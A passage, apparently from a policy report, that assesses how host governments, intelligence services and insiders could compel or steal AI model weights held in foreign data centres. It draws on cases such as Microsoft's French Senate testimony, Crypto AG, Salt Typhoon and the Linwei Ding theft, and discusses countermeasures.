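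Essential equivalence is a useful test for a host country because it requires protection comparable to that at home, not perfection. It covers practice and remedies as well as statutes. An assessor who borrows it should compare the host with what the home state actually does, since American critics of the judgment complained that the court held the United States to a standard that some European intelligence services did not meet. A finding that a country is safe also may not last. The court has struck down two of the three agreements, and a finding can lapse because of a change in a body that nobody considered when making it.

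### What Microsoft could not promise the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He told a senator that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that the senator's question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for schools, town halls and other local administrations. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

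Carniaux added that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded and that no European company had been affected in recent years, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Both may well be true, but neither contradicts his answer, which was about what Microsoft could be made to do. Having a French subsidiary with servers in France did not change that. The French Senate's *Commande publique Essentiel*, which summarizes the inquiry, concluded that the French state had not risen to the challenge of protecting public data from the technology giants.

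The senator's question is worth asking any company that would operate a site holding weights. The company should say which governments' orders to hand over data it would obey, and what usable data it could hand over.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 2026 export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to DW, the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. The order did not expose any weights, but it showed that the company's home government can suddenly make a foreign site useless. A host that has paid for such a site will probably want some control over it in return.

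### France's ownership rules and the European dispute

France responded to American jurisdiction by regulating who owns cloud providers. The 2022 version of SecNumCloud, a security certificate from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% of the capital each and 39% in total. These rules are meant to keep the provider from having a parent company that a foreign government could give orders to. A speaker told a French National Assembly inquiry that France's Health Data Hub, which had used Microsoft's cloud, chose the French provider Scaleway in 2026.

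France wanted similar conditions in an EU-wide certificate for cloud services. Several other governments and the American industry objected, and a 2024 draft left the conditions out. The certificate was still unfinished in June 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

The European Commission took up the dispute in its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Level 1 requires the infrastructure and customer data to stay in the EU but allows foreign control. Level 2 also requires staff to be in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented its home state from accessing customer data or disrupting the service. Level 3 requires European control and staff who are EU citizens, with an exception for providers from countries the Commission has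 approved. Level 4 drops the exception and requires the provider to control its software.

Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of public-sector work would need only level 1 and about 1% would need level 4. It also explains that technical measures cannot get a company to level 3, because the test is who controls the company. An American firm would likely need a joint venture under European control, like S3NS, which works with Google and is a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales.

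Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the bill to mostly preserve the status quo. They argue that Level 2 leaves room for "sovereign" clouds that involve large American providers, and that the bill ignores dependence on foreign hardware. Allowing such clouds is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's testimony unless the provider cannot read the data, because a company that must obey an order cannot also promise to prevent access. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the bill was still a proposal as of 18 November 2026 and that many non-European companies and groups consider it discriminatory. Mondaq does not expect adoption before 2027.

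These rules aim to protect European customers from the provider's home state by making the provider answer only to European governments. An American developer that had to put its model on a level 3 cloud would therefore be giving a working copy to a European company with European staff. That might be safe in a country with strong courts, but a host with weak courts could adopt the same rules, also in the name of sovereignty, and gain control of everyone with access to the machines.

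### Apple's iCloud in China

Chinese law requires certain data about people in China to stay there. In February 2018, Apple transferred the iCloud service for its mainland Chinese users to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, and moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China. Until then, Apple had kept the keys in the United States, and a Chinese official who wanted the contents of an account had to go through the American legal system.

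From 2018, the local company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, could receive a Chinese order directly, and somebody in China could decrypt the data. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had also made the Chinese company the legal owner of its customers' iCloud data. American law restricts American companies from giving the contents of communications to foreign police, but this arrangement let the Chinese authorities ask Guizhou-Cloud Big Data instead of Apple. Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. The newspaper found no proof that the Chinese government had used the arrangement to read iCloud data.

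That lack of proof offers little reassurance, because secret orders in any country may never become public. Apple's brand, its software and most of its promises to users stayed the same after the move, but the operator and the keys were now both in a place where the Chinese government could give orders. If Apple had moved only the servers and kept the keys in America, Chinese officials would have had access only to encrypted files.

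### Who can be made to deliver the weights

The disputes suggest four questions about a site: who owns the weights and the companies involved, who operates the machines, who holds the encryption keys, and which of these people and companies the host country can jail or fine.

A host country can compel somebody to deliver a usable model if the people and companies it can punish together have either a copy of the weights and the means to decrypt it, or access to a machine where the weights are already decrypted. For example, if one local employee can copy the files and another can fetch the keys, the host can obtain the model by pressuring both. An assessor can run the same test for every other state with a claim, starting with the operator's home state.

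Establishing who owns a company takes some investigation, and the proposed EU audits are a good model for it. According to ComplexDiscovery, auditors would ask for every direct and indirect shareholder, up to the ultimate owners, from level 2 upwards. Even a local partner with a small stake may appoint the site's manager. A host country can also punish a company through its business there as well as by imprisoning staff, so a company with a large business in the country has a lot to lose even if none of its staff live there.

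Suppose an American developer keeps its weights in an Indian data centre that a British company runs through an Indian subsidiary. The developer has no staff or assets in India. It stores the weights encrypted and sends the keys from the United States each time the machines start.

India can order the subsidiary to give access and technical help, and can imprison its managers if they refuse, but it cannot require the subsidiary to decrypt files it has no keys for. The stored copy is therefore fairly safe, though officials could use the subsidiary's help to reach a running machine that has the weights in its memory.

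Britain also has a claim, through the parent company. If the parent controls the site's systems from Britain, the home secretary could probably give it a technical capability notice and forbid it to tell the developer. The parent has no keys either, but it may be able to change the software on the Indian machines from London. The United States can order the developer to stop sending keys, which would shut the site down at the next restart, but it can't send anybody to fetch the disks.

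Now suppose the developer opens an office in Bangalore, and an engineer there has permission to fetch the keys. India can order the engineer to get the keys and the subsidiary to supply the files, so it can lawfully obtain the model even though the building, the operator and the law have not changed. The developer could prevent this by requiring two people in the United States to approve every release of a key. Replacing the British operator with an American one would remove Britain's claim but not India's.

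### Where the comparison with cloud data fails

European data law mainly covers personal data. Anyone whose data a company exports can complain to a regulator, which is how one campaigner brought down two transatlantic agreements. But if a host copies model weights, the owner may be the only party with a case, and it may not know about the copying. The law is starting to cover non-personal data too. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, under the EU bill a country approved for level 3 must not be able to use its control of a provider to get unlawful access to such data. But that condition protects the EU's public bodies as customers and does not help a foreign developer worried about a European government.

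Stolen weights also keep their value even if the developer loses all its customers, because anybody with enough chips can run the model. A copied email account is mostly of interest to somebody investigating its owner, and it goes out of date as the owner writes new messages elsewhere. An operator's record of resisting most requests for user data is weak evidence that it would keep weights safe, because a single order is enough to take the whole asset. An operator that wrongly grants one user-data request in a thousand has failed one customer.

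The cloud disputes were mostly about keeping the company's home government away from the data, while an owner of weights held abroad worries chiefly about the host government. Measures that help with the first problem can make the second worse. Local ownership, local staff and locally held keys protected European customers from the US government, but they would leave an American developer with nobody at the site whom its own government could protect or give orders to.

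## The reach of intelligence services outside the law

Intelligence reach, the second of the five criteria, means what an intelligence service can and would do without serving a legal order on the owner, the operator or their staff. The service can try to take the weights without asking, which leaves the company no order to contest, unlike the open government demands that began the disputes over cloud data. The service may still be acting lawfully under its own country's rules, since many states authorise secret operations.

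The criterion has four parts:

- Capability on home ground: how easily the host's services could get at a site on their own territory.
- Motive: what they would gain from a copy of the weights or from a hold over the site.
- Restraint: which laws, overseers and likely consequences would stop them.
- Openness to penetration: how easily a third state could work its way into the host's networks, suppliers or agencies.

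The chance that the host's own service takes the weights is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The first depends on the service's motive and restraint, and the second on its capability and the developer's protections. As a hypothetical example, a service with a 5% chance of trying over ten years and a 60% chance of succeeding would pose a 3% risk over that period. Most competent services have a good chance of success on their own territory, so hosts probably differ more in how likely their services are to try than in how likely they are to succeed. The risk from a third state is additional to this.

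### What a service can do at home

A foreign service has to reach a data centre from a distance or send people who risk arrest. The host's own service has neither problem, and it has influence over most of the outsiders a site depends on. Utilities that the state owns or licenses supply the electricity and water. The telecoms companies that connect the site already work with the security services on lawful surveillance. Local builders construct the building before the developer moves in. The government also decides which foreign engineers and auditors get visas, and its customs officers handle the equipment suppliers send.

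This influence lets a service learn a great deal about a site and gives it many chances to place somebody helpful nearby, though it isn't enough by itself to obtain the weights. (The staff criterion covers recruitment of the site's own employees.) The biggest advantage may come after a theft, because a company that suspects one would normally go to the police, who work for the same government as the thief.

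### Project Raven and ToTok

The UAE's Project Raven shows how quickly a state can acquire hacking skills. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), drawing on reporting by Reuters, says that the UAE hired the Baltimore contractor CyberPoint in 2009 to help it build its own version of America's National Security Agency. CyberPoint staffed the project with more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. CyberPoint's US export licence allowed surveillance work but forbade it to target Americans. The team first targeted members of Islamic State, then foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists, and it also began collecting Americans' communications.

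Around the start of 2016 the UAE moved the work to a local company, DarkMatter, which had no American licence. The evidence from then on is unusually strong because three former managers admitted the facts under oath in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of September 2021. The Emirati company, which the agreement doesn't name, lacked the expertise to run hacking operations until it hired the Americans at higher pay. They carried on in the same building with the same computers and obtained data from thousands of targets around the world, including companies. The firm paid about $750,000 for one hacking tool and more than $1.3 million for a package that included another. The three men agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million between them, and prosecutors deferred the charges.

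An intelligence service that looks unskilled today therefore does not make a wealthy host much safer. The UAE case is also a reason not to rely on licence conditions. The conditions applied to an American contractor, whose staff reportedly did not always follow them, and the UAE then changed contractors. But the admitted conduct ended in 2019 and did not include a theft from a data centre, so it is better evidence of capability and weak restraint than of any current interest in model weights.

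The evidence on ToTok, a chat app that millions of people downloaded, is thinner. In December 2019, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool* described it as a spying tool of the Emirati government. The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified assessment that outsiders cannot check. The investigation found that a data-mining firm linked to the app had offices in the same building as the country's signals intelligence agency. Fortune (2019) repeated the newspaper's finding that the app's publisher had links to DarkMatter. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

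The UAE had long blocked FaceTime, WhatsApp and other calling apps, AP reported, while Emirati media promoted ToTok to expatriates as a free way to call home. Security researchers told DW that the app's design would allow spying without any exploit or back door. If the state did use ToTok to spy, as alleged, it did not need to break into phones, because it had blocked the alternatives and users handed over their data through the app. A host could put a data centre in a similar position by approving only one telecoms carrier or one local operator. An assessor should therefore ask how many suppliers the developer can really choose from, and who owns them.

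### Crypto AG and spying among allies

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 and owned it for decades. The company sold encryption machines to foreign governments, and the agencies could break the encryption on many customers' machines. Switzerland is a rich, neutral country with strong courts, and would do well on most lists of safe hosts. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020) reports that a joint investigation by The Washington Post and two public broadcasters revealed the ownership.

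The Swiss foreign intelligence service discovered in autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG, according to *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The service gathered technical details so that it could read the weakly encrypted traffic too, and later it got dependable access with American consent. It kept its knowledge to itself while the federal police tried and failed, in 1994 and 1995, to establish who owned the company. No defence minister learned of the arrangement until 2019. The committee found that the cooperation had been legal and that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

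Very few people knew about the Crypto AG case. At the foreign intelligence service, only the successive heads and at most two other employees knew, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial translation with commentary. The report also describes a second Swiss manufacturer, which sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies.

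A minister may therefore sincerely believe that no foreign service is active around a data centre, promise as much, and be wrong. Overseers may also not see harm to foreigners as the main problem. Swissinfo reported that Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, called the eavesdropping a service to the country. An American developer in Switzerland would have had little to fear from this operation, since its own government was behind it, but a developer from almost anywhere else would have had more reason to worry about Swiss-made security equipment.

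In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that showed how widely allies spy on one another. One disclosure was that the NSA had tapped the German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had also used its partnership with Denmark's foreign intelligence service to spy on Merkel and other senior officials in neighbouring countries. DR cited nine sources and a 2015 internal Danish inquiry, according to Reuters' *U.S. spied on Merkel and other Europeans through Danish cables* (2021). According to The National, Denmark is a hub for undersea cables, and the two agencies' joint system mainly produced intelligence on terrorism, Russia and China.

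Snowden's documents also included slides about the hacking of Belgacom, a Belgian telecoms company, by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Belgacom filed a criminal complaint in July 2013. The investigation that followed involved federal police, the domestic secret service, military intelligence and a Dutch security firm (The Intercept, 2018). The Belgian federal prosecutor's confidential findings later leaked. According to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*, British authorities refused to help, saying that cooperation would endanger Britain's sovereignty, security and public order. South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’* reports that the prosecutor found too little evidence to charge anybody.

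Belgium had strong reasons to investigate, because the suspect was foreign and the victim was a major Belgian company in which the state held a large stake. Yet its investigation produced only an unpublished report. If a host country's own intelligence service copied an American company's weights, the same kinds of agency would be both investigators and suspects.

### Salt Typhoon and the danger from a third state

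In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several American telecoms companies. The hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

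Carriers handle such requests through dedicated lawful-intercept systems. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers reached these systems and breached at least nine firms over two years. The official announcement did not describe a break-in to the intercept systems. In January 2025, Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that the hackers' methods and the specific systems they targeted were still undisclosed. The theft is an official finding, but the account of how the hackers carried it out rests mostly on press reports.

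If those reports are right, a foreign service benefited from access that the US government had required for its own lawful use. Access that a host country orders a data centre operator to maintain creates the same risk. The case also makes it harder to treat the United States as a secure baseline, since the intrusions happened there even though it has some of the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

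Later discoveries support the same conclusion. In February 2026 the FBI found that somebody had gained access to an unclassified system containing data from its surveillance work, and that phone numbers of people under surveillance had probably leaked. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm (*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, 2026). In August a House committee reported that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment and data centre space in the United States despite government crackdowns (DiMolfetta, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, 2026). One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

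Other host countries could also be targeted. A CISA alert (2025) describes Chinese intrusions into telecoms, government, transport, hotel and defence networks on several continents. A third state may also gain influence through ordinary business, which is why links between the Emirati AI company G42 and China matter.

### What an outsider can measure

Four kinds of evidence bear on intelligence reach, and each is partly public.

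| Evidence | What an outsider can observe | What needs classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Public attributions of hacking | The accused state, some victims and dates | Operations that nobody detected or announced |
| Spyware purchases | Deals that surface in court records or leaks | Full inventories and lists of targets |
| Oversight bodies | Their powers, independence and published findings | Whether they know about a given operation |
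| Intelligence-sharing agreements | Often, that a partnership exists | Its terms, and what the partners do to each other |

Attributions depend on who investigates and whom they are willing to accuse. The United States named China over Salt Typhoon within weeks of the first press reports, but a Belgian prosecutor's spokesman said the Belgacom case was "too delicate" to discuss. Counting attributions will therefore make allied services look more restrained than they are.

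Governments also hide known weaknesses. CISA commissioned a report in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks, then withheld it for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's office was briefed in 2023 and pushed for publication, but it took a lawsuit to get the report released. A foreign company should expect a host government to be less open than this about its own weaknesses.

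Known spyware purchases are good evidence that a government is willing to hack, but phone spyware is little evidence that it can get into a data centre. The absence of known purchases is almost useless as evidence, because purchases can stay secret. The Raven purchases became public through a criminal case that depended on former insiders talking.

Oversight is the most useful of the four for an outsider. The Swiss committee obtained operational files and questioned 32 current and former federal employees before publishing findings that embarrassed the government. A country where this can happen deserves more credit than one that has no scandals but also no body able to uncover them. But the committee acted 27 years after the service learned the truth, and the service had meanwhile destroyed correspondence with foreign partners that it should have kept. Such oversight may discourage a service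 from stealing routinely, but it is unlikely to stop a particular operation in time.

Intelligence-sharing agreements are the hardest to interpret. An ally caught spying on its partner risks losing the shared intelligence, but an agreement can also give a partner's intelligence service access that it can use to spy, as in Denmark.

An assessor can use public evidence to judge restraint moderately well and to infer some motives from past targets. Capability on home ground mostly has to be assumed, and information about openness to penetration is mostly secret. A developer can ask its home government for a classified briefing, though that government may withhold information to protect a partnership. Without a briefing, a prudent assessor would assume that a capable third state is already inside the host's telecoms networks.

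### Would an allied service steal weights?

Developers and governments that favour hosting in friendly countries can argue that an ally's intelligence service would not steal the weights. The argument has three premises: the ally doesn't need to steal them, being caught would do it too much harm, and it can get access by asking.

The first premise is plausible for today's public models. An ally's ministries can buy access to them, and can download open weights for work that must stay in-house. But when they buy access, they depend on the developer, which can log their requests, refuse some uses and cut them off. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone gave every ally a reason to want its own copy. That reason gets stronger if armed forces come to depend on a model, because commanders will not want a foreign company to see their plans or a foreign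 government to be able to switch off their tools. An ally with its own frontier developer has less need to steal a model, but few countries have such a developer.

The second premise concerns deterrence, which works as long as *V* is less than *p* × *C*. *V* is the value of a copy to the ally, *p* is the chance that the victim discovers the theft and traces it, and *C* is the ally's loss if that happens, measured in the same unit as *V*. If *p* is 20% and *C* is 10, the ally is deterred from stealing anything worth less than 2. If military uses then raise the value of the weights from 1 to 5, the loss from getting caught has to be above 25 to deter the theft.

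The known cases suggest that *C* has been low. Belgium's prime minister promised "appropriate steps" if investigators confirmed a foreign state's involvement, but five years later prosecutors had charged nobody. After the Danish revelations, France's Europe minister spoke of the need for trust between allies. A country that hosts AI data centres has more to lose than Britain did in Belgium, since the United States could stop exporting chips to it and developers could take their next projects elsewhere. The penalty would probably also grow with the weights' military value, but *p* would not grow by itself, because copying would be no easier to notice and the host's own police would still handle the investigation. The victim's government might even prefer silence to a public break with an ally. Deterrence is therefore the premise that a home state can do most to strengthen, by announcing penalties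 in advance and insisting on ways to detect copying that don't depend on the host.

An ally can sometimes get what it wants by asking. The Americans agreed to give the Swiss service what it needed to read messages from Crypto AG's weakened machines, though only as far as they thought necessary. An ally might similarly get generous use of a model, perhaps including a special version for its armed forces, without getting the weights. The more the weights matter militarily, the more likely the home state is to refuse. A refusal also undermines the first premise, because it leaves the ally with a need it can't meet openly.

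The argument is therefore fairly strong for a public model in a friendly country that depends on American chips, and weak for an unreleased model that armies would want. It also covers only the ally's own intelligence service, not a rival that has broken into the ally's networks.

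## Local staff and the insider threat

A government can also obtain model weights through the people who look after them. The third criterion is how easily a government could recruit or coerce someone who works at or for a foreign site, and how much that person could then take.

### Recruited, coerced and planted insiders

A recruited insider agrees to help a state or a competitor, usually for money or out of conviction. A coerced insider helps because somebody threatens them or their family. A planted insider was already working for an intelligence service when they applied for the job.

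Intelligence services can recruit insiders anywhere, sometimes cheaply. Prosecutors accused Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. A jury convicted him of espionage and he received 200 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. A host country's own intelligence service has some extra advantages in recruiting, because its officers can approach an employee without risking arrest, appeal to patriotism and promise that the police will not investigate.

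The choice of host country affects the risk of coercion more than any other insider risk. A foreign intelligence service that wants to threaten a technician in Virginia needs some hold over him, such as relatives in its own country. A host government has a hold over almost everyone at a site on its territory, because it can arrest them and their families live within its reach. If a foreign worker's residence permit depends on the job, the government can also threaten to expel the whole household. In a country with a general legal duty to assist intelligence work, officers may not need to threaten anyone. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces.

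How easily a state can plant an agent among local staff depends on how well the employer can check applicants. The host state issues the identity papers and keeps the criminal records used in background checks, so its intelligence service can give an agent a clean history with genuine documents. A third state's agent usually has to rely on forged papers or a real but misleading career. If local law stops a foreign employer from seeing these records, the developer has only interviews and references, which makes it easier for either state to plant an agent. A host that insists on clearing the site's staff itself may keep out a rival's agents, but it also gets to choose who works there.

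### What each job can reach

A disloyal cleaner poses a very different risk from a disloyal administrator. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), a proposal to restrict who works on Pentagon cloud systems, distinguishes between direct and indirect access. Direct access means being able to reach a system physically or change it through software, while indirect access means being able to learn about it, such as its network layout, security controls or access logs. Someone with only indirect access cannot copy weights but can tell a thief where to look.

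The table applies this distinction to a site that holds weights, assuming a cautious design in which the developer keeps as much work as possible in its home country.

| Role | What the person can reach | Must be on site? | Where the staff can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, cleaners, power and cooling staff | Doors, cameras and cables; shift times and layout | Yes | Mostly local hires |
| Hardware technicians | Disks, ports and running machines | Yes | Local hires, or home-state staff if the host grants visas |
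| Cloud administrators | Operating systems, networks, accounts and logs | No | The home state, working remotely |
| The developer's engineers | Model files and the software that runs them | No | The home state |
| People who approve the release of keys | The means to decrypt stored weights | No | The home state only |

Only the first two groups have to be in the country, and only the first needs local hires. Developers may still prefer local technicians, who cost less, know the suppliers and can come in the middle of the night. Remote administration gives hackers another way in, through the connection from the developer's home country, and makes the site hard to repair if that connection fails.

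An assessor can use the map to find the smallest number of people within the host's reach who could together copy a usable model. If one local administrator can read the decrypted files and send them out, that number is one, and the secrecy of the weights depends on whether that person resists pressure. The count should include combinations with outsiders, because a guard who cannot operate the machines can still let in an intelligence officer who can.

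The risk also grows with the number of people in each sensitive role. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of betraying the developer over some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical *p* of 0.5%, the risk is about 5% for ten people and about 22% for fifty. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by needing fewer people in these roles, even if it doesn't know which of them to distrust.

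### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The job brought him into contact with Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, an American legal group, Abouammo began using Twitter's internal tools in 2014 to collect the email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of Saudi dissidents, which he passed to Binasaker.

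Middle East Eye reported that the trial covered a $42,000 watch from a Saudi official, two $100,000 transfers, and his searches for two users. The Federalist Society puts the transfers at more than $300,000 in total. A jury convicted him in 2022, and that December a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison for his part in passing user information to the Saudi royal family, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

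An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned only his conviction for obstructing the FBI's investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have charged him over a false invoice in Seattle, where he lived, not California. The ruling did not concern whether he had spied.

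Prosecutors accused another employee, Ali Alzabarah, of accessing thousands of accounts for Saudi Arabia. He left the United States, so he has not stood trial.

Saudi Arabia obtained dissidents' data through Abouammo, a Twitter employee who managed relations with celebrities, without having a data centre on its soil or control over where he lived. His ordinary work brought him into contact with Saudi officials, and Twitter's tools gave him access to dissidents' internet addresses, which his job does not seem to have required. A host government would have many more such contacts with a foreign developer, because local managers have to deal with ministries over permits, electricity and customs, and officials can get to know them without arousing suspicion.

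### Linwei Ding and Google

Thiergart's example of the insider risk at home, the engineer who left Google with confidential chip designs, was Linwei Ding, a Chinese national. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the company's networking hardware.

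While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He offered potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's technology. In December 2023 he moved the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge saw evidence only of "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

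The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

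On the evidence the judge accepted, Ding fits none of the three types well, since no state had recruited, threatened or planted him. He was an ambitious employee who saw that he could build a business from what he had access to. A host country can encourage people like him without sending agents, by offering generous funding to anyone who can build a local AI company and asking few questions about how they learned to do it. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

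The Ding case is weaker evidence about the theft of model weights than about the theft of designs. Ding took documents, which are small and resemble what an engineer normally reads. The weights of a large model are far bigger, so they are harder to steal unnoticed, as long as someone is monitoring what leaves the site.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which relies on engineers around the world, got round this rule by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised engineers abroad. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that engineers in China had helped maintain the department's systems this way for nearly a decade. The systems held the most sensitive information below the classified level, including material that directly supports military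 operations.

The engineer in China described a task and sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the Pentagon's system. One contractor employed about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. It advertised the job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He also said that engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the arrangement at least produced a recording and a witness.

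Federal guidance on maintenance work already called for technically qualified escorts. Pentagon officials had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to do the work directly, but the Microsoft manager who negotiated with them considered this too expensive. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. Its 2025 security plan mentioned "escorted access", but ProPublica found no reference in it to China or foreign engineers.

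Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer in China abused the arrangement. The Pentagon opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit, but had reported no results from either by December 2025. The case is evidence of how a large company weakened a staffing rule to save money, but it cannot show how often foreign staff misuse access.

After the exposure, Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon changed its own rules in September. It limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries", required escorts who understand the technology they supervise, and told providers to log every command along with the countries of origin of the escort and the person supervised. In December, Congress required the Pentagon to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to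 its cloud.

A developer with a foreign site could end up with the reverse of Microsoft's arrangement, in which a local technician works on the machines while an engineer in the developer's home country watches over a video link. The engineer might have the skill that Microsoft's escorts lacked, but a camera may not show what the technician has plugged into the back of a server.

### Countermeasures and their limits

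**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their job needs. It would have made Abouammo much less useful to the people paying him. This is hard to maintain when a system breaks, because whoever repairs it usually needs deep access. Companies then grant emergency permissions, which an insider can obtain by waiting for an emergency or causing one.

**Two-person approval** requires a second person to agree before anybody releases a key or copies a model. Suppose each of two employees has a 2% chance of betraying their employer. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both do is 0.04%. But a host government that has coerced one employee can then try the other. If that works half the time, the chance that both do is 1%, or 25 times higher. Two approvers in the same city therefore protect against a greedy employee much better than against the local security service. Putting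 one of them in the home state restores most of the benefit, as long as that person understands the request, unlike Microsoft's escorts, who could not judge what they saw.

**Rotation** moves staff between tasks or sites. A recruit may lose his access before an intelligence service can use him, and his successor may notice something odd. But a single shift may be long enough to copy a model, and rotation increases the number of people who have had access. Rotation is more useful against slow thefts like Ding's than against sudden ones.

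Vetting can catch false identities, debts and undisclosed ties to a foreign state, but it is less effective against risks that arise after hiring. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking files three years later, so even a perfect check when he started might have found nothing. Vetting files can also help foreign states find people to recruit if they are stolen. About a decade ago, hackers whom ProPublica describes as Chinese state-sponsored stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances.

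**Monitoring** mostly catches insiders after they have acted. Google detected Ding's theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but only after he had been uploading files for about a year. Prosecutors charged him 22 months after the first uploads, and Abouammo about five years after he began looking up dissidents, though their employers may have become suspicious well before that. One of Microsoft's escorts told ProPublica that malicious code would "absolutely" be discovered, but added, "Will that get caught before damage is done? No idea." Court cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate because they leave out insiders who were never caught.

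Staff from the home state are harder for the host to pressure than local staff, especially if their families stay home and their postings are short. The host can still detain them while they are in the country or cancel their visas. A small group of foreign technicians is also easy for an intelligence service to identify and watch. The developer gains most by giving home-state staff the few jobs that combine physical access with technical skill, and letting local employers hire the guards and cooling engineers.

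All of these measures depend on punishment more than they appear to. American courts could reach Ding and Abouammo, but Alzabarah left the United States. A local employee who copies weights for the host country's intelligence service may have nothing to fear from courts there or in the developer's home country, though the developer can dismiss him if it finds out.

### Selecting staff by nationality

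Many people object to choosing staff by passport because it treats individuals as suspects based on where they were born and overlooks thieves of an acceptable nationality. Erickson told ProPublica that he had no reason to suspect anybody more because of their country of origin. Abouammo was an American citizen, and Wei was serving in the US Navy. A rule against Chinese citizens would have excluded Ding, but the judge found that his motive was to make money, which has nothing to do with citizenship.

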